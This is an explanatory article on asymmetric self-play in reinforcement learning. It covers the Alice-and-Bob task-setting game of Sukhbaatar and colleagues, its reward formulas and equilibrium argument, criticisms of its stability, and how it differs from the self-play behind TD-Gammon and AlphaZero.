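# Asymmetric self-play, in which one agent sets tasks and another learns to solve them

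## What is asymmetric self-play, and what problem was it meant to solve?

Asymmetric self-play trains an artificial agent by pairing it with a second agent that sets its tasks. An agent is a program that acts in an environment, for example by moving through a simulated maze or controlling a robot. The task-setter earns reward when its tasks are hard for the task-solver. The task-solver earns reward by completing them, and researchers keep this agent when training ends. Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017) introduced the method for small mazes and simulated bodies in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*. Other groups later applied it to robot arms and language models.

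One of their test environments is a maze on a small grid. A wall with a door cuts the grid in two, and the maze also holds a light switch and a key switch that works the door. The task-setter, which Sukhbaatar and colleagues named Alice, walks to the light switch and turns on the light. It then toggles the key switch so that the door opens, and outputs a special STOP action. Control of the same body now passes to the task-solver, Bob, which must put everything back as it was. The sooner Bob finishes, the more it earns. In a variant for environments that can start afresh, the maze resets and Bob must reproduce what Alice did. No person writes down the task in either version. (In the actual runs Bob answered only for objects visible in the state it had to restore, so if Alice had started in the dark, Bob could leave the door open.)

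All this is practice for a target task, which is a task with a reward from outside the game. In the maze, the target task is to reach a flag on the far side of the wall. At the start the light is off and the door is closed, so the agent has to find the light switch, work the key switch and walk through the door. An untrained agent rarely does all of that by accident, but Bob has already spent many rounds working switches and doors. Sukhbaatar and colleagues explained on a poster for the paper that outside rewards are often hard to obtain, so they let the agent generate its own tasks and rewards.

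### Learning from reward, and what happens when reward is rare

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from the consequences of its actions. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Narvekar, Peng and colleagues, 2020) sets out the standard terms. A state is the condition of the environment at one moment, such as where the agent stands and whether the light is on. At each time step, the agent observes the state and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and gives the agent a number called the reward. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end. The agent's policy, usually a neural network, is the rule it uses to choose actions. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode of T steps, G = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, and training aims to find a policy with the highest possible expected return.

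Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained their agents with policy gradient. After each episode, the learning rule compares the return with a running estimate of what the agent usually gets. If the return was better than the estimate, the rule makes the actions in that episode somewhat more probable, and if it was worse, less probable. The rule therefore needs returns that differ, but many tasks have sparse rewards, which are given only on success and not for partial progress. An episode that ends one step from the goal then gets the same return as one spent walking into a wall. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains that because every failed attempt has the same total, the agent has no information to guide its search before the first success.

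The first success must then come by chance, and the chance shrinks very fast as the reward gets farther away. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) gives a simple example, a row of n states in which only an unbroken run of right choices leads to the reward. A random sequence of actions reaches the reward with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which is one attempt in 1,024 for 10 states, about one in a million for 20, and about one in a billion for 30.

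In most environments an agent can recover from a wrong step, but random moves may still rarely reach a distant goal. The simplest environment in the 2017 paper is a hallway of 25 positions with a limit of 30 steps. Suppose the agent starts at one end, with the goal 24 moves away at the other, and moves left or right with equal chance, staying in place if it moves left against the end wall. Of the 2³⁰ possible sequences of moves, 5,924 reach the goal in time, or about one in 181,000. The real hallway has a third action, "stop", which ends the episode and which the agent must choose exactly at the goal. If the agent picks among the three actions with equal chance, the probability of success from end to end falls below one in ten billion. Sukhbaatar and colleagues drew the start and the goal at random, so many of their tasks were far shorter, but they found that plain policy gradient still had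 very few successes at first and learned slowly.

Encouraging the agent to visit more varied states does not always help either. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes a toy environment whose state is a string of n bits. Each action flips one bit, and the agent must turn a random starting string into a random target string. A standard learning algorithm solved this for strings of up to 13 bits. According to the paper, such algorithms are bound to fail above 40 bits, even with bonuses for exploration, because there are too many strings to try (2⁴⁰ is about a trillion).

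The usual remedy is reward shaping, which means writing a richer reward by hand so that the agent is also rewarded for getting closer to the goal. This is easy for the bit string, where the reward can depend on how many bits already match. For a robot it takes much more work. Andrychowicz and colleagues cite a toy-brick-stacking project whose cost function had five fairly complicated terms, each needing a careful weight. In a maze, straight-line distance to the goal is misleading wherever a wall stands in the way. The length of the shortest path is an accurate measure of progress, but *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019) points out that computing that path is the same as solving the navigation problem. Shaping can also lead the agent to learn something slightly different from what its designers want. In their robot experiments, Andrychowicz and colleagues got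 better results from plain success-or-failure rewards than from shaped ones, provided they used their own technique for learning from failures.

### Goals and curricula

Another approach is to give the agent other tasks that it can already sometimes do, and let it work up to harder ones. The policy then needs the task as an input. A goal-conditioned policy receives a description of the desired end state along with the current state, so it is written π(s, g) instead of π(s). Bob's policy is goal-conditioned, and its inputs are the current state of the maze and the state that Bob must bring about. One network then serves every goal, and practice on one goal can improve performance on others. *DISCOVER* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2025) gives this generalisation from simpler goals to harder ones as the reason for recasting a single sparse-reward task as a family of goals.

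The difficulty then becomes choosing the goals. Diaz-Bone and colleagues note that a goal can be too hard for the agent ever to achieve, which wastes the experience, or too easy to teach it anything new. The useful goals lie in between, and they change as the agent improves.

The order and difficulty of the tasks an agent trains on make up its curriculum. Narvekar and colleagues illustrate the idea with Quick Chess, a children's game that begins with only pawns on a five-by-five board, then adds the king, then more pieces and a larger board until the child is playing chess. Researchers have trained machines this way since the early 1990s. Narvekar and colleagues found that people had built most curricula for reinforcement learning by hand, separately for each problem. This is laborious because, for each new environment, someone must know the domain well enough to invent the intermediate tasks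 and must guess which tasks will be easy for a half-trained network, which may differ from those that are easy for a person. *AURA* (2025), a paper on generating curricula with language models, describes practical curriculum design as still heuristic and sensitive to the particular setting.

### Where the idea came from

Games offered an early example of a curriculum that nobody had to write. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) described a program that learned partly by playing itself. The program played as both Alpha, which adjusted the weights in its scoring formula after every move, and Beta, which kept the same formula for the whole game. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's formula, so the opponent grew stronger whenever the learner did. After 28 games, Samuel considered the program's play "better-than-average".

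Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, carried the idea much further in backgammon. A single neural network, starting from random weights, chose the moves for both sides. It played terribly at first, and games lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 when people play. After 200,000 games, a network that saw only the raw board, with no expert knowledge built in, had reached a strong intermediate level. Tesauro's explanation of why this worked bears directly on sparse reward. Backgammon uses dice and its pieces mostly move forward, so even random play eventually ends in a win for one side and always produces a reward. In a game without dice, he warned, two random players might repeat the same positions forever, and the network would never receive its final reward.

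Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, define self-play as an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself. When the copies play both sides of the same game, the self-play is symmetric. This approach led to the programs that mastered Go and chess, but it requires a game whose rules supply an opposing side and a result. A maze with a flag in it has neither, and Sukhbaatar and colleagues say in their poster that they wanted to fill this gap.

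Research on curiosity supplied a reward that comes from inside the agent. In *POWERPLAY*, Schmidhuber (2011) describes such agents, which he had been building since the 1990s. They learn a model that predicts the effects of their actions, and they earn reward when the model improves. Simpler versions reward the agent for reaching states it has seldom visited. Schmidhuber also recounts a system from 1997 to 2002 that comes close to a two-agent game. Two modules proposed experiments to each other, written as small programs, and bet on the outcomes. The winner of each bet gained what the loser lost, so each module could gain by finding things that the other could not yet predict. The roles were still symmetric, since both modules proposed experiments and placed bets.

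PowerPlay searches for tasks directly. In each round it looks for a new task and a modified solver such that the old solver fails the task, the new solver succeeds at it, and the new solver can still do everything the old one had learned. The search accepts the first such pair it can find and verify, which biases it toward the simplest task the old solver can't do. Alice's reward in the 2017 game favors much the same kind of task. To guarantee that the solver doesn't forget, PowerPlay rechecks old skills whenever a change to the solver might affect them, which the 2017 method does not do. Schmidhuber expected that this checking would often take more time than the search for new tasks.

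Sukhbaatar and colleagues say the closest earlier work is a robotics paper, *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots* (2013). Baranes and Oudeyer wanted robots to acquire many skills, and thought it inconceivable that an engineer would design and tune a reward for each. They also saw weaknesses in plain curiosity. A robot that seeks out its largest prediction errors can get stuck on things it will never learn to predict. A robot that explores its own movements may learn ten ways to push a ball forward when it would be better off learning to push it in ten directions.

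So their robot chose goals. It divided the space of possible outcomes, such as the positions its hand might reach, into regions and recorded how close it came to each goal it tried. A region's interest was the size of the change in competence between the older and newer halves of the recent attempts there. About 70 per cent of the time, the robot picked a region with probability proportional to its interest and drew the next goal from it. Otherwise it mostly drew from the whole space, and occasionally it returned to a goal close to one it had done badly on. Competence did not change on goals the robot had mastered or could not reach, so it became less likely to choose them. On a simulated arm, a four-legged walker and an arm with a fishing rod, this method led the robot to progressively harder goals, and it learned more efficiently than with goals chosen at random.

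In that scheme, the designers fixed the formula for choosing goals and described the space of goals in advance, using coordinates that the program could divide and sample. Hand positions are easy to describe this way. A combination such as "light on, door open, key switch toggled" is harder, and the full state of a complicated simulation is harder still.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues replaced both. Their task-setter, Alice, is a neural network that learns by reinforcement, and her reward depends on how long the solver, Bob, takes. She proposes a task by carrying it out, so any state she can reach can serve as a goal and nobody has to supply coordinates. When the environment resets and Bob must copy Alice, the task is also known to be possible, because she has just done it. The method doesn't measure novelty separately, so a state that Bob has seen many times remains a good task for as long as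 he has trouble reaching it. They acknowledge that the method works only where the environment can return to its starting state or where Bob can undo, at least very nearly, what Alice did, and neither is possible when, for example, a robot breaks an egg.

Interest in the method rests on two claims. One is that the game builds a useful curriculum without people choosing the tasks or their order. People still choose the environment, the limit on steps and the test that decides whether the solver has succeeded. The claim would be much weaker if a task-setter that acted at random, and learned nothing, produced equally good solvers.

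The other claim is that the resulting solver can handle tasks it did not train on. The 2017 version of this claim was modest, since Bob still trained on the target task with outside reward, and the question was whether he needed fewer episodes. A stronger version is zero-shot generalisation, in which the solver succeeds without further training on holdout tasks, which are test tasks excluded from training. Neither version follows from the curriculum claim. Schmidhuber had already cautioned that it is always possible to construct outside tasks on which an agent's self-made practice doesn't help, and that this practice may even slow the agent down.

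## How does the Alice and Bob game work?

Alice and Bob take turns controlling the same body. Sukhbaatar and colleagues call them two "minds" of a single agent. In most of their experiments each mind is a small neural network with two layers of 50 units. The two networks have the same design but separate weights, so Bob doesn't automatically learn what Alice learns. Each episode has a step limit that covers both turns, so if the limit is 30 and Alice uses four steps, Bob has 26 left.

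### One episode, step by step

An episode starts with the environment in some state s₀. Alice acts until she picks STOP, leaving the environment in a new state, s_A. For example, in the 25-position hallway, she might start at position 6, walk to position 10 and stop.

In the reverse game, Bob takes over at position 10 (s_A) and must get back to position 6 (s₀). In the repeat game, Alice's STOP also resets the environment, so Bob starts at position 6 (s₀) and must reach position 10 (s_A). In both versions, the episode ends when Bob reaches the target or the steps run out.

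Researchers have to define what counts as reaching the target, because Bob will almost never reproduce a state exactly in a continuous simulation. Sukhbaatar and colleagues chose a different test for each environment. In Mountain Car, where a car has to rock back and forth to build up enough speed to climb out of a valley, Bob succeeds if his final state is within a distance of 0.2 of Alice's. For a simulated worm that swims by bending two joints, they compared only the worm's location, with a margin of 0.3. In the strategy game StarCraft, Bob must end up with at least as much ore and as many workers, barracks, supply depots and marines as Alice had. The test affects what Bob practises, so if the worm's posture doesn't count, he has a reason to learn to swim to a location but not to hold a pose.

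The reverse game requires an environment where Bob can undo what Alice did, and Sukhbaatar and colleagues add in their slides that undoing it should take about the same time. The hallway meets this condition. Mountain Car does not, because Alice would have to climb the hill while Bob would only have to roll back to the start, which is far easier, so Sukhbaatar and colleagues used only the repeat game there. The repeat game requires an environment that can return to its starting state at least once. The maze allows both versions, and they tried both. They used the reverse game for the worm even though its movements are not perfectly reversible.

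The repeat game is easy to run in a simulator. In *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation*, Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues (2021) gave Alice and Bob separate copies of a simulated table with the same starting arrangement of objects. A later robotics paper, *Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Robotic Manipulation through Automatic Task Generation* (2024), describes only the repeat form of asymmetric self-play.

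### The rewards

At the end of the episode both players receive a reward that depends only on how long the two turns took:

R_B = −γ·t_B

R_A = γ·max(0, t_B − t_A)

R_B is Bob's total reward and R_A is Alice's. The number of steps Alice takes before STOP is t_A, and the number Bob takes to complete the task is t_B. The longest an episode can last is t_Max. If Bob fails, the rule sets t_B to all the time he had, which is t_Max − t_A. The factor γ only scales the rewards to a convenient size. (In most writing on reinforcement learning, γ stands for a discount on later rewards, which is something else.)

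This example uses t_Max = 30 and γ = 0.033, which is close to 1/30 and so keeps every reward between −1 and 1. With these values, four possible episodes go as follows.

| Alice's steps (t_A) | Bob's result | t_B | Bob's reward (R_B) | Alice's reward (R_A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | succeeds in 10 steps | 10 | −0.330 | 0.198 |
| 4 | fails | 26 | −0.858 | 0.726 |
| 10 | fails | 20 | −0.660 | 0.330 |
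| 15 | fails | 15 | −0.495 | 0 |

Bob's reward is never positive, and he gets no bonus for succeeding. If he succeeds on the last step, he receives the same reward as if he had failed. He can increase his reward only by finishing sooner, which encourages him to find short routes as well as to complete the task.

For Alice, the last three rows follow a simple formula. When Bob fails, t_B is t_Max − t_A, and putting this into her reward gives

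R_A = γ·max(0, (t_Max − t_A) − t_A) = γ·max(0, t_Max − 2t_A).

Each extra step lowers Alice's reward by 2γ, because it adds one step to her own time and takes one away from Bob's. Her reward reaches zero at half the episode, here 15 steps, and stays there for longer tasks. Among the tasks Bob can't do, the shortest therefore gives her the highest reward. Sukhbaatar and colleagues conclude that Alice's optimal behavior is to find the simplest tasks that Bob cannot complete, which should be only just beyond what he can already do.

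That conclusion assumes Bob is reasonably quick at the tasks he can do. Alice's reward depends on the gap between their times, and a failure counts as the longest time Bob could have taken. If Alice takes four steps and Bob takes 20 to succeed, she earns 0.528, compared with 0.330 for a ten-step task that he fails. So a short task that Bob does slowly can earn her more than a longer one he can't do at all. Such a task still seems useful for training, since Bob can learn to do it faster.

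At the start of training, Alice acts at random and seldom gets far, so Bob's first tasks are easy. As Bob improves, the task that earns Alice the most reward changes. If he learns to do the four-step task in four steps, for example, her reward for it falls from 0.726 to zero, and she has to look for another, perhaps one of five or six steps. Sukhbaatar and colleagues argue that, under strong assumptions, this process can settle only when Bob gets from any state to any other as fast as possible.

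*Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) includes a small test of Alice's side of the game. Alice starts at a fixed goal, and Bob has to return to it from wherever she stops. The test replaced the learning Bob with one programmed to succeed only from within a certain radius of the goal. After ten rounds of training, Alice had settled on a spot just outside that radius, as the formula predicts.

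The same paper points out a weakness in Alice's reward. Whenever Bob is faster than Alice, the "max" in the formula makes her reward zero, whether he beat her by one step or ten. If Bob improves more quickly than she does, most of her attempts get no reward, and her network has little to learn from. Alice then has the same sparse-reward problem that the game was supposed to remove for Bob.

The slides on the method use a slightly different rule for failure, which sets t_B to the full t_Max. Alice then earns γ·(t_Max − t_A) when Bob fails, so each extra step she takes lowers her reward by γ instead of 2γ, and a ten-step task that Bob fails earns her 0.660. The shortest task he fails still earns her the most, but her reward no longer falls to zero halfway through the episode.

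Later versions of the game dropped the time terms and rewarded Alice only for Bob's failure. *Learning Goal Embeddings via Self-Play for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Sukhbaatar, Denton and colleagues, 2018) made this change and also fixed the length of both turns. In its maze, Alice always took five steps and Bob had seven. The step limit replaces the earlier penalty on Alice's time, because it prevents her from making a task harder just by walking farther.

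### What each player sees

Alice's policy, π_A(s_t, s₀), takes the current state and the episode's starting state as inputs. Bob's policy, π_B(s_t, g), takes the current state and his target g, which is s₀ in the reverse game and s_A in the repeat game.

Neither player observes the other acting. Alice's inputs contain nothing about Bob's network or his past results, so she learns what he can do only through her reward. Bob receives the state he has to reach but not the actions that led to it. He can take a shorter route than Alice's, and his reward encourages him to find one.

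### Adding the target task

Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained Bob on the game and the target task together. Before each episode, the program randomly chooses either a round of the game or an attempt at the target task. The researchers had Bob rather than Alice attempt the target task because the game teaches him to get efficiently from one state to another.

Bob's network takes a target state as its second input, but the target task doesn't supply one. In the maze, for example, nobody tells Bob what everything should look like when he reaches the flag. Sukhbaatar and colleagues therefore fill the second input with zeros. If a real target state could also be all zeros, they add a third input, a single bit that marks whether the episode is self-play or the target task. The rest of the network stays the same, so Bob can use what he learned about doors and switches in the game when he tries to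 reach the flag. They note that the second input could also hold a description of the task, which would let one Bob learn several tasks.

Bob can learn some things only from the target task. For example, the flag doesn't exist during the game. The worm's target task is to eat green apples and avoid red bombs, and the game has neither. If Bob trained only on the game, he would know how to swim but have no reason to prefer apples to bombs.

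The slides give the usual mix as 20 per cent target task and 80 per cent game. Target-task episodes made up 10 per cent of the mix for the worm and only 1 per cent for Mountain Car. The researchers did not mix the two in the hallway, where the target task is nearly the same as the game. These figures show that most of the training in the mixed experiments was on the game, although Plappert and colleagues, who later trained Bob on the game alone, describe the earlier work as training mostly on target tasks.

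Sukhbaatar and colleagues count only target-task episodes when they measure how fast Bob learns, so their results leave out the time he spends playing the game. They treat those rounds as "free" because they use no outside reward. Their slides state the underlying assumption that interacting with the environment takes few resources. That is often reasonable in a simulator, where defining or measuring the outside reward may take more effort. It would be much less reasonable for a physical robot that wears out and takes as long to play a round of the game as to attempt the real task.

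### Why Alice performs the task herself

Alice walks to a goal instead of naming one because naming goals would require some way to generate them, and in a complicated environment most candidates are useless. In *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, joint angles drawn at random for a seven-jointed robot arm mostly described impossible positions, with part of the arm passing through another object. Plappert and colleagues mention a related difficulty with objects on a table. Placing the objects at random scatters them but is unlikely to produce an interesting goal, such as the gripper holding an object in the air.

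Alice sets tasks by taking ordinary actions and choosing when to stop, so the environment allows every state she reaches. As she becomes more likely to take certain actions, she also becomes more likely to set certain tasks.

Alice also communicates the task by performing it. The target is a state of the environment, recorded in the same form as the observations Bob already receives, so the two players need no language or code for tasks. However, Alice can only ask for an end state. She can't ask Bob to swim in a circle, because a worm that does so ends up where it started. Sukhbaatar and colleagues list extensions in their slides, including an Alice who communicates tasks without doing them and one who proposes a hypothesis for Bob to test.

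The tasks must also be possible. In the repeat game, Bob can succeed by copying Alice if the same actions always have the same effects and he has enough time. He has enough time when Alice uses no more than half the episode, because at least as many steps remain as she used. If she uses more than half, he may not have time to copy her, but she gets no reward for such a task and so has no incentive to set it.

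In the reverse game, Alice's route shows only that one can get from s₀ to s_A, but Bob has to go from s_A to s₀. Suppose Alice can slide down a slope in three steps and climbing back takes at least 12. Even a perfect Bob would need 12 steps, so Alice would earn 0.033 × (12 − 3), or about 0.3, every time. Because Bob could not reduce this reward, Alice might never look for another task. Sukhbaatar and colleagues warn that the way back can be so much longer that Alice does best to concentrate on one challenge, while Bob learns fast routes for only some of the others.

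Because Alice performs the tasks she sets, the environment must be reversible or resettable. A simulator can usually be reset, though this takes some computing time. On a real table, someone or something has to put every object back before Bob's turn.

The time limit also restricts Alice's tasks. In a 30-step episode, she earns nothing for a task longer than 14 steps, so if every episode began in the same place, Bob would get little practice far from it. The hallway experiment avoids this problem if the starting positions vary enough. In their 2018 paper, Sukhbaatar and colleagues instead had Alice and Bob play up to four games in a row within an episode. Whenever Bob succeeded, the next game began from the states the players had just reached, so a series of short tasks could take them through the door into the second room.

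## Is the task-solver guaranteed to learn every task?

In a small, idealised world it is, provided that training reaches an equilibrium, meaning a pair of policies that neither agent can improve while the other stays fixed. Sukhbaatar and colleagues argue that at any equilibrium of the Alice and Bob game, Bob gets from every state to every other in the fewest possible steps. Their argument needs several conditions:

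- The environment has a finite number of states, and an action taken in a given state always has the same effect.
- Both policies are tables. Bob's table has a separate entry for each pair of current state and target, so he can change one entry without disturbing the others. (In the 25-position hallway, with three actions, it holds 25 × 25 × 3 = 1,875 numbers.)
- Episodes start in random states, and every state has some chance of being the start.
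- The agents play the repeat game, or they play the reverse game in a world where the way back always takes as long as the way out.

### The argument and its gaps

At equilibrium, Alice earns no reward from any task. She earns a reward only when Bob takes longer than the t_A steps she took. But if he did, he could improve his policy by switching to the shortest route, which takes at most t_A steps because Alice completed the task in that many. The agents would therefore not be at an equilibrium.

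Suppose Bob takes nine steps from state X to state Y when five would do. If Alice ever sets this task, Bob could gain by learning the shorter route, so the agents are not at an equilibrium. If she never sets it, she could earn 4γ in an episode that starts at X by walking the five-step route to Y and stopping. She could therefore improve her policy, so this isn't an equilibrium either. At an equilibrium, then, Bob can't be slower than necessary on any task.

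The claim that Alice earns nothing is true under these conditions. Shortest routes to one target don't conflict with each other, so Bob can adopt them without doing worse elsewhere. He also has enough time for any task that earns Alice a reward. But the claim depends on actions having predictable effects. Suppose a lever opens a door on half of all pulls. Alice can pull once and stop if the door opens, but Bob will then need two pulls on average, however good his policy is, so Alice keeps earning a reward.

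The claim that Bob has no slow spots needs the random starts, since Alice must sometimes begin at X. It also has a gap, because the published argument leaves out the time limit. Bob's table could be useless for every task that takes half the episode or more, since these never earn Alice anything, and the agents would still be at an equilibrium. The hallway has tasks of up to 24 moves, so a guarantee for all of them would need a limit of at least 49 steps. (There is a smaller gap in the pseudocode, which counts the step on which Alice outputs STOP as part of her time. If Bob wastes only one step, she still earns nothing.)

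The same reasoning gives a weaker result for the later version of the game, in which Alice earns 1 if Bob fails and 0 if he succeeds. At an equilibrium, Bob would succeed at every task that Alice can set within her fixed number of steps, but he would have no reason to finish quickly.

Bob taking the shortest route in every task is an equilibrium, because he can't improve and Alice earns nothing whatever she does. This doesn't prove that training will reach that equilibrium.

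### Learning in small steps

The argument assumes that Alice can replace her whole policy at once if another would earn more. Policy gradient instead makes small adjustments based on episodes that have happened. Sukhbaatar and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that with small, local updates the guarantee covers only the tasks that Alice has some probability of setting, which may not be all of them.

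This can happen with just three rooms in a row, numbered 1 to 3. The agents play the repeat game with a limit of ten steps. Bob does every task at full speed except going from room 1 to room 3, where he follows his table and walks left into the wall. When an episode starts in room 1, Alice steps into room 2 and stops. Bob copies her in one step, so she earns nothing. If she went on to room 3, she would earn 6γ, because she would use two steps and Bob would use the remaining eight without succeeding.

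To set that task, Alice has to change two entries in her table, which currently has her stop in room 2 and turn back in room 3. She must instead walk on in room 2 and stop in room 3. Neither change helps her without the other. If she walks on but still turns back, she never stops in room 3, and if she still stops in room 2, she never reaches room 3. If she tries each change one time in a hundred, the task comes up in about one in 10,000 of the episodes that start in room 1. If she never tries them, Bob never practises the task, and neither agent gets any signal that it is missing.

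A task farther from Alice's habits may need ten such changes together. She is unlikely to make them all by chance, so the task-setter now faces the problem of sparse reward. *It Takes Four to Tango* (2022), a paper on generating curricula with several agents, makes the related criticism that Alice can propose only goals she has learned to reach, so her own ability to explore limits what Bob practises. Early in training, she may set similar, simple goals in many episodes.

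A common precaution is an entropy bonus, a small extra reward for keeping action probabilities spread out, which makes Alice less likely to abandon an action entirely. Sukhbaatar and colleagues used one in all their self-play experiments with neural networks, but not in the hallway experiment.

### Worlds and policies outside the assumptions

Small updates make a good equilibrium hard to reach. In a world that isn't fully reversible, the reverse game can also have bad equilibria, in which Bob is fast at only some tasks and neither agent could do better by changing its own behavior, however large the change. This can happen on a slope that takes longer to climb than to slide down, if no other task earns Alice more.

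Sukhbaatar and colleagues say they can make no guarantee for neural networks. The same weights serve every task, so Bob can't correct one task in isolation as he can with a table, and an update that helps with one target may make him worse at another. Sharing weights can also help, because Bob may learn to do things that Alice never asked for. In their 2018 follow-up, they trained Bob to control a simulated four-legged ant, and he travelled no more than 0.7 units during the game. When they then gave him the same goal signal ten times in a row, he travelled an average of 6 units or more. This is encouraging, but it shows only that he could keep walking in a direction, not that he would learn any particular task that Alice neglects.

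### Why Alice may teach only one direction

In the swimming worm experiment, Alice neglected some tasks. Sukhbaatar and colleagues plotted where she handed over to Bob at different stages of one training run. These locations changed as Bob learned to solve her tasks, but Alice favored one direction. Ideally, she would have taught Bob to get from anywhere to anywhere, but the researchers write that she was mostly teaching him to move one way.

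Alice's reward doesn't discourage this. If she sets task i with probability p_i and earns r_i from it, her expected reward is the sum of p_i·r_i, which cannot exceed the largest r_i. Suppose that swimming north, south, east and west each earn her 0.5. She averages 0.5 whether she divides her time equally or always goes north. If north earns 0.6 instead, she does best by always going north. Sukhbaatar and colleagues describe her as looking for the single hardest thing for Bob rather than the range of things he finds hard.

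As Bob learns to swim north, Alice's reward for going north falls, which should lead her to try other directions. But she may be able to restore the reward by swimming a little farther north, which is probably a smaller change to her policy than learning to swim south. Bob's tasks would then get harder but not more varied.

As a remedy, Sukhbaatar and colleagues propose training several Alices, with a penalty to stop them from adopting the same policy, or more generally finding a reward that encourages Alice to cover a wider range of behavior. In the 2018 follow-up, they kept a single Alice and gave her an entropy bonus, with a weight of 0.01 for the ant and 0.003 for the worm. By the end of training, the ant's goals lay in all directions, and they report that a large bonus was important for keeping the goals diverse. They had also changed the rewards and fixed the length of each turn, so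 comparing the ant with the worm doesn't isolate the effect of the bonus. An entropy bonus also rewards variety in individual actions, which doesn't always produce variety in destinations.

Alice also has no record of the tasks she has already set. *Memory Augmented Self-Play* (Sodhani and Pahuja, 2018) gave her one, using a recurrent network that summarised earlier episodes and passed the summary to her policy. When the states were projected onto two dimensions, the average distance between the start and end of her tasks rose from 0.0192 to 0.1079, and the end points covered a wider area. On a maze task, the agent trained with this Alice learned faster, although all the agents ended with similar rewards. The memory made it easier for Alice to avoid repeating tasks, but her reward still didn't require her to.

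### The dispute over instability

The most serious early criticism came from Carlos Florensa, David Held and others at Berkeley, who argued in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* that the game's asymmetry makes Alice's role hard to learn, so she often gets stuck.

In the same test with a programmed Bob, the researchers waited until Alice had settled just outside the radius from which he could return to the goal, then enlarged that radius by hand, as if Bob had suddenly improved. Alice's attempts all clustered around a spot that was now well inside his range, so they all earned zero reward. This gave her policy no signal to learn from, and it stayed where it was. The researchers considered making her actions more random or restarting her from scratch, but they thought these fixes would fail in a realistic problem, where Alice would need a policy about as complex as Bob's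 to find anything he can't do.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues replied in a footnote to the 2018 version of their paper that the analysis relied on a sudden jump in Bob's policy relative to Alice's, which they said is unlikely in practice. The footnote responds to *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Held, Florensa and colleagues, 2017), a companion to the Florensa paper from the same group. The final version of the companion paper refers readers to the Florensa paper for the analysis.

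The reply has some force, because Alice's attempts vary and some may still land beyond Bob's range after he improves. Suppose the distances at which she stops form a bell curve around her favourite spot. If Bob's range grows to one standard deviation past that spot, about 16 per cent of her attempts still fall outside it and earn a reward, so learning can move her outward. If it grows to three standard deviations past, only about one attempt in 740 does. The danger therefore depends on how fast Bob improves compared with how widely Alice explores, and a jump made by hand can't show how often he improves too fast for her in real training.

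But the footnote doesn't cover a failure that the Berkeley group saw when nobody moved Bob by hand. They trained both agents to steer a point through a G-shaped maze, with Alice starting at the goal and Bob having to return to it. This worked better than drawing Bob's starting points at random, but he never learned to reach the goal from more than 40 per cent of the starting points.

However, the maze result may not be evidence of instability. Alice chose her velocity from a single bell curve, as is common for continuous actions, and such a policy tends to settle on one direction. Sukhbaatar and colleagues had divided continuous actions into a few discrete choices, which lets Alice keep trying several quite different actions. The Berkeley researchers acknowledge that discrete choices reduce the problem, and they attribute the failure to both the bell curve and Alice's sparse rewards. They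 don't report how much each contributed.

The method did not fail in every experiment Held and colleagues ran. On two tasks with a simulated ant, asymmetric self-play led to faster learning than training on randomly drawn goals, though slower learning than their own goal generator. Their plots make asymmetric self-play look faster than it was, because they omit the episodes used to train Alice, which were as numerous as Bob's. These experiments fit better with the claim that Alice can get stuck than with the claim that she always will.

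In later work on robot arms, Plappert and colleagues still had Alice and Bob play 20 per cent of their games against past versions of each other, to improve stability and avoid forgetting. An earlier Bob may fail tasks that the current Bob has mastered, so Alice can earn rewards in these games even when she earns none against the current Bob.

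## How does it differ from the self-play that mastered Go and chess?

In Go and chess, one policy plays both sides and learns from the results. Both players have the same aim, and the rules decide who has won. Neither player sets tasks, because the difficulty comes from the opponent, a copy of the learner that improves as the learner does. Sukhbaatar and colleagues distinguished their own method by its rewards. Agents in checkers, backgammon and Go compete for an external reward, whereas the rewards in the Alice and Bob game are internal.

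Go and chess are zero-sum games, in which whatever one player gains, the other loses. They are also very nearly symmetric. Zhang and colleagues define a symmetric game as one in which both players choose from the same strategies and swapping the players only swaps the payoffs. In chess, White has a small advantage from moving first, but a match is symmetric if each player takes White half the time.

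### The landmark systems

Tesauro's backgammon program, TD-Gammon, was the first great success of this approach. A later version, which also used some expert knowledge, trained on 1.5 million games against itself. It then played 40 games against Bill Robertie, a former world champion, and finished one point behind.

In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from random weights, without any human games. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, the year before. DeepMind then applied a more general version, AlphaZero, to chess, shogi and Go. In chess it overtook Stockfish, a leading conventional program, after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, it won 155 games, lost six and drew the rest.

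These programs learn from a search as well as from wins and losses. David Wu, who built the open-source Go program KataGo along the same lines, explains the training loop in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. A neural network takes a board position and outputs a list of plausible moves and each player's chance of winning. A search then plays out those moves and the likely replies, and uses the same network to evaluate the resulting positions. The search usually finds better moves than the network's first guesses. So the program plays many games against itself using the search, trains the network to predict the moves the search chose, and repeats with the improved network. The network therefore gets a correction at each move, as well as the result at the end. Bob had nothing like this in the 2017 game. Because the achievements in Go and chess are partly due to search,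 they don't measure what self-play does by itself.

OpenAI Five, which played the team video game Dota 2, did not use search. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0, and then won 99.4 per cent of more than 7,000 games against the public. It played 80 per cent of its training games against its current self and 20 per cent against past versions, the same split that Plappert and colleagues later used for Alice and Bob.

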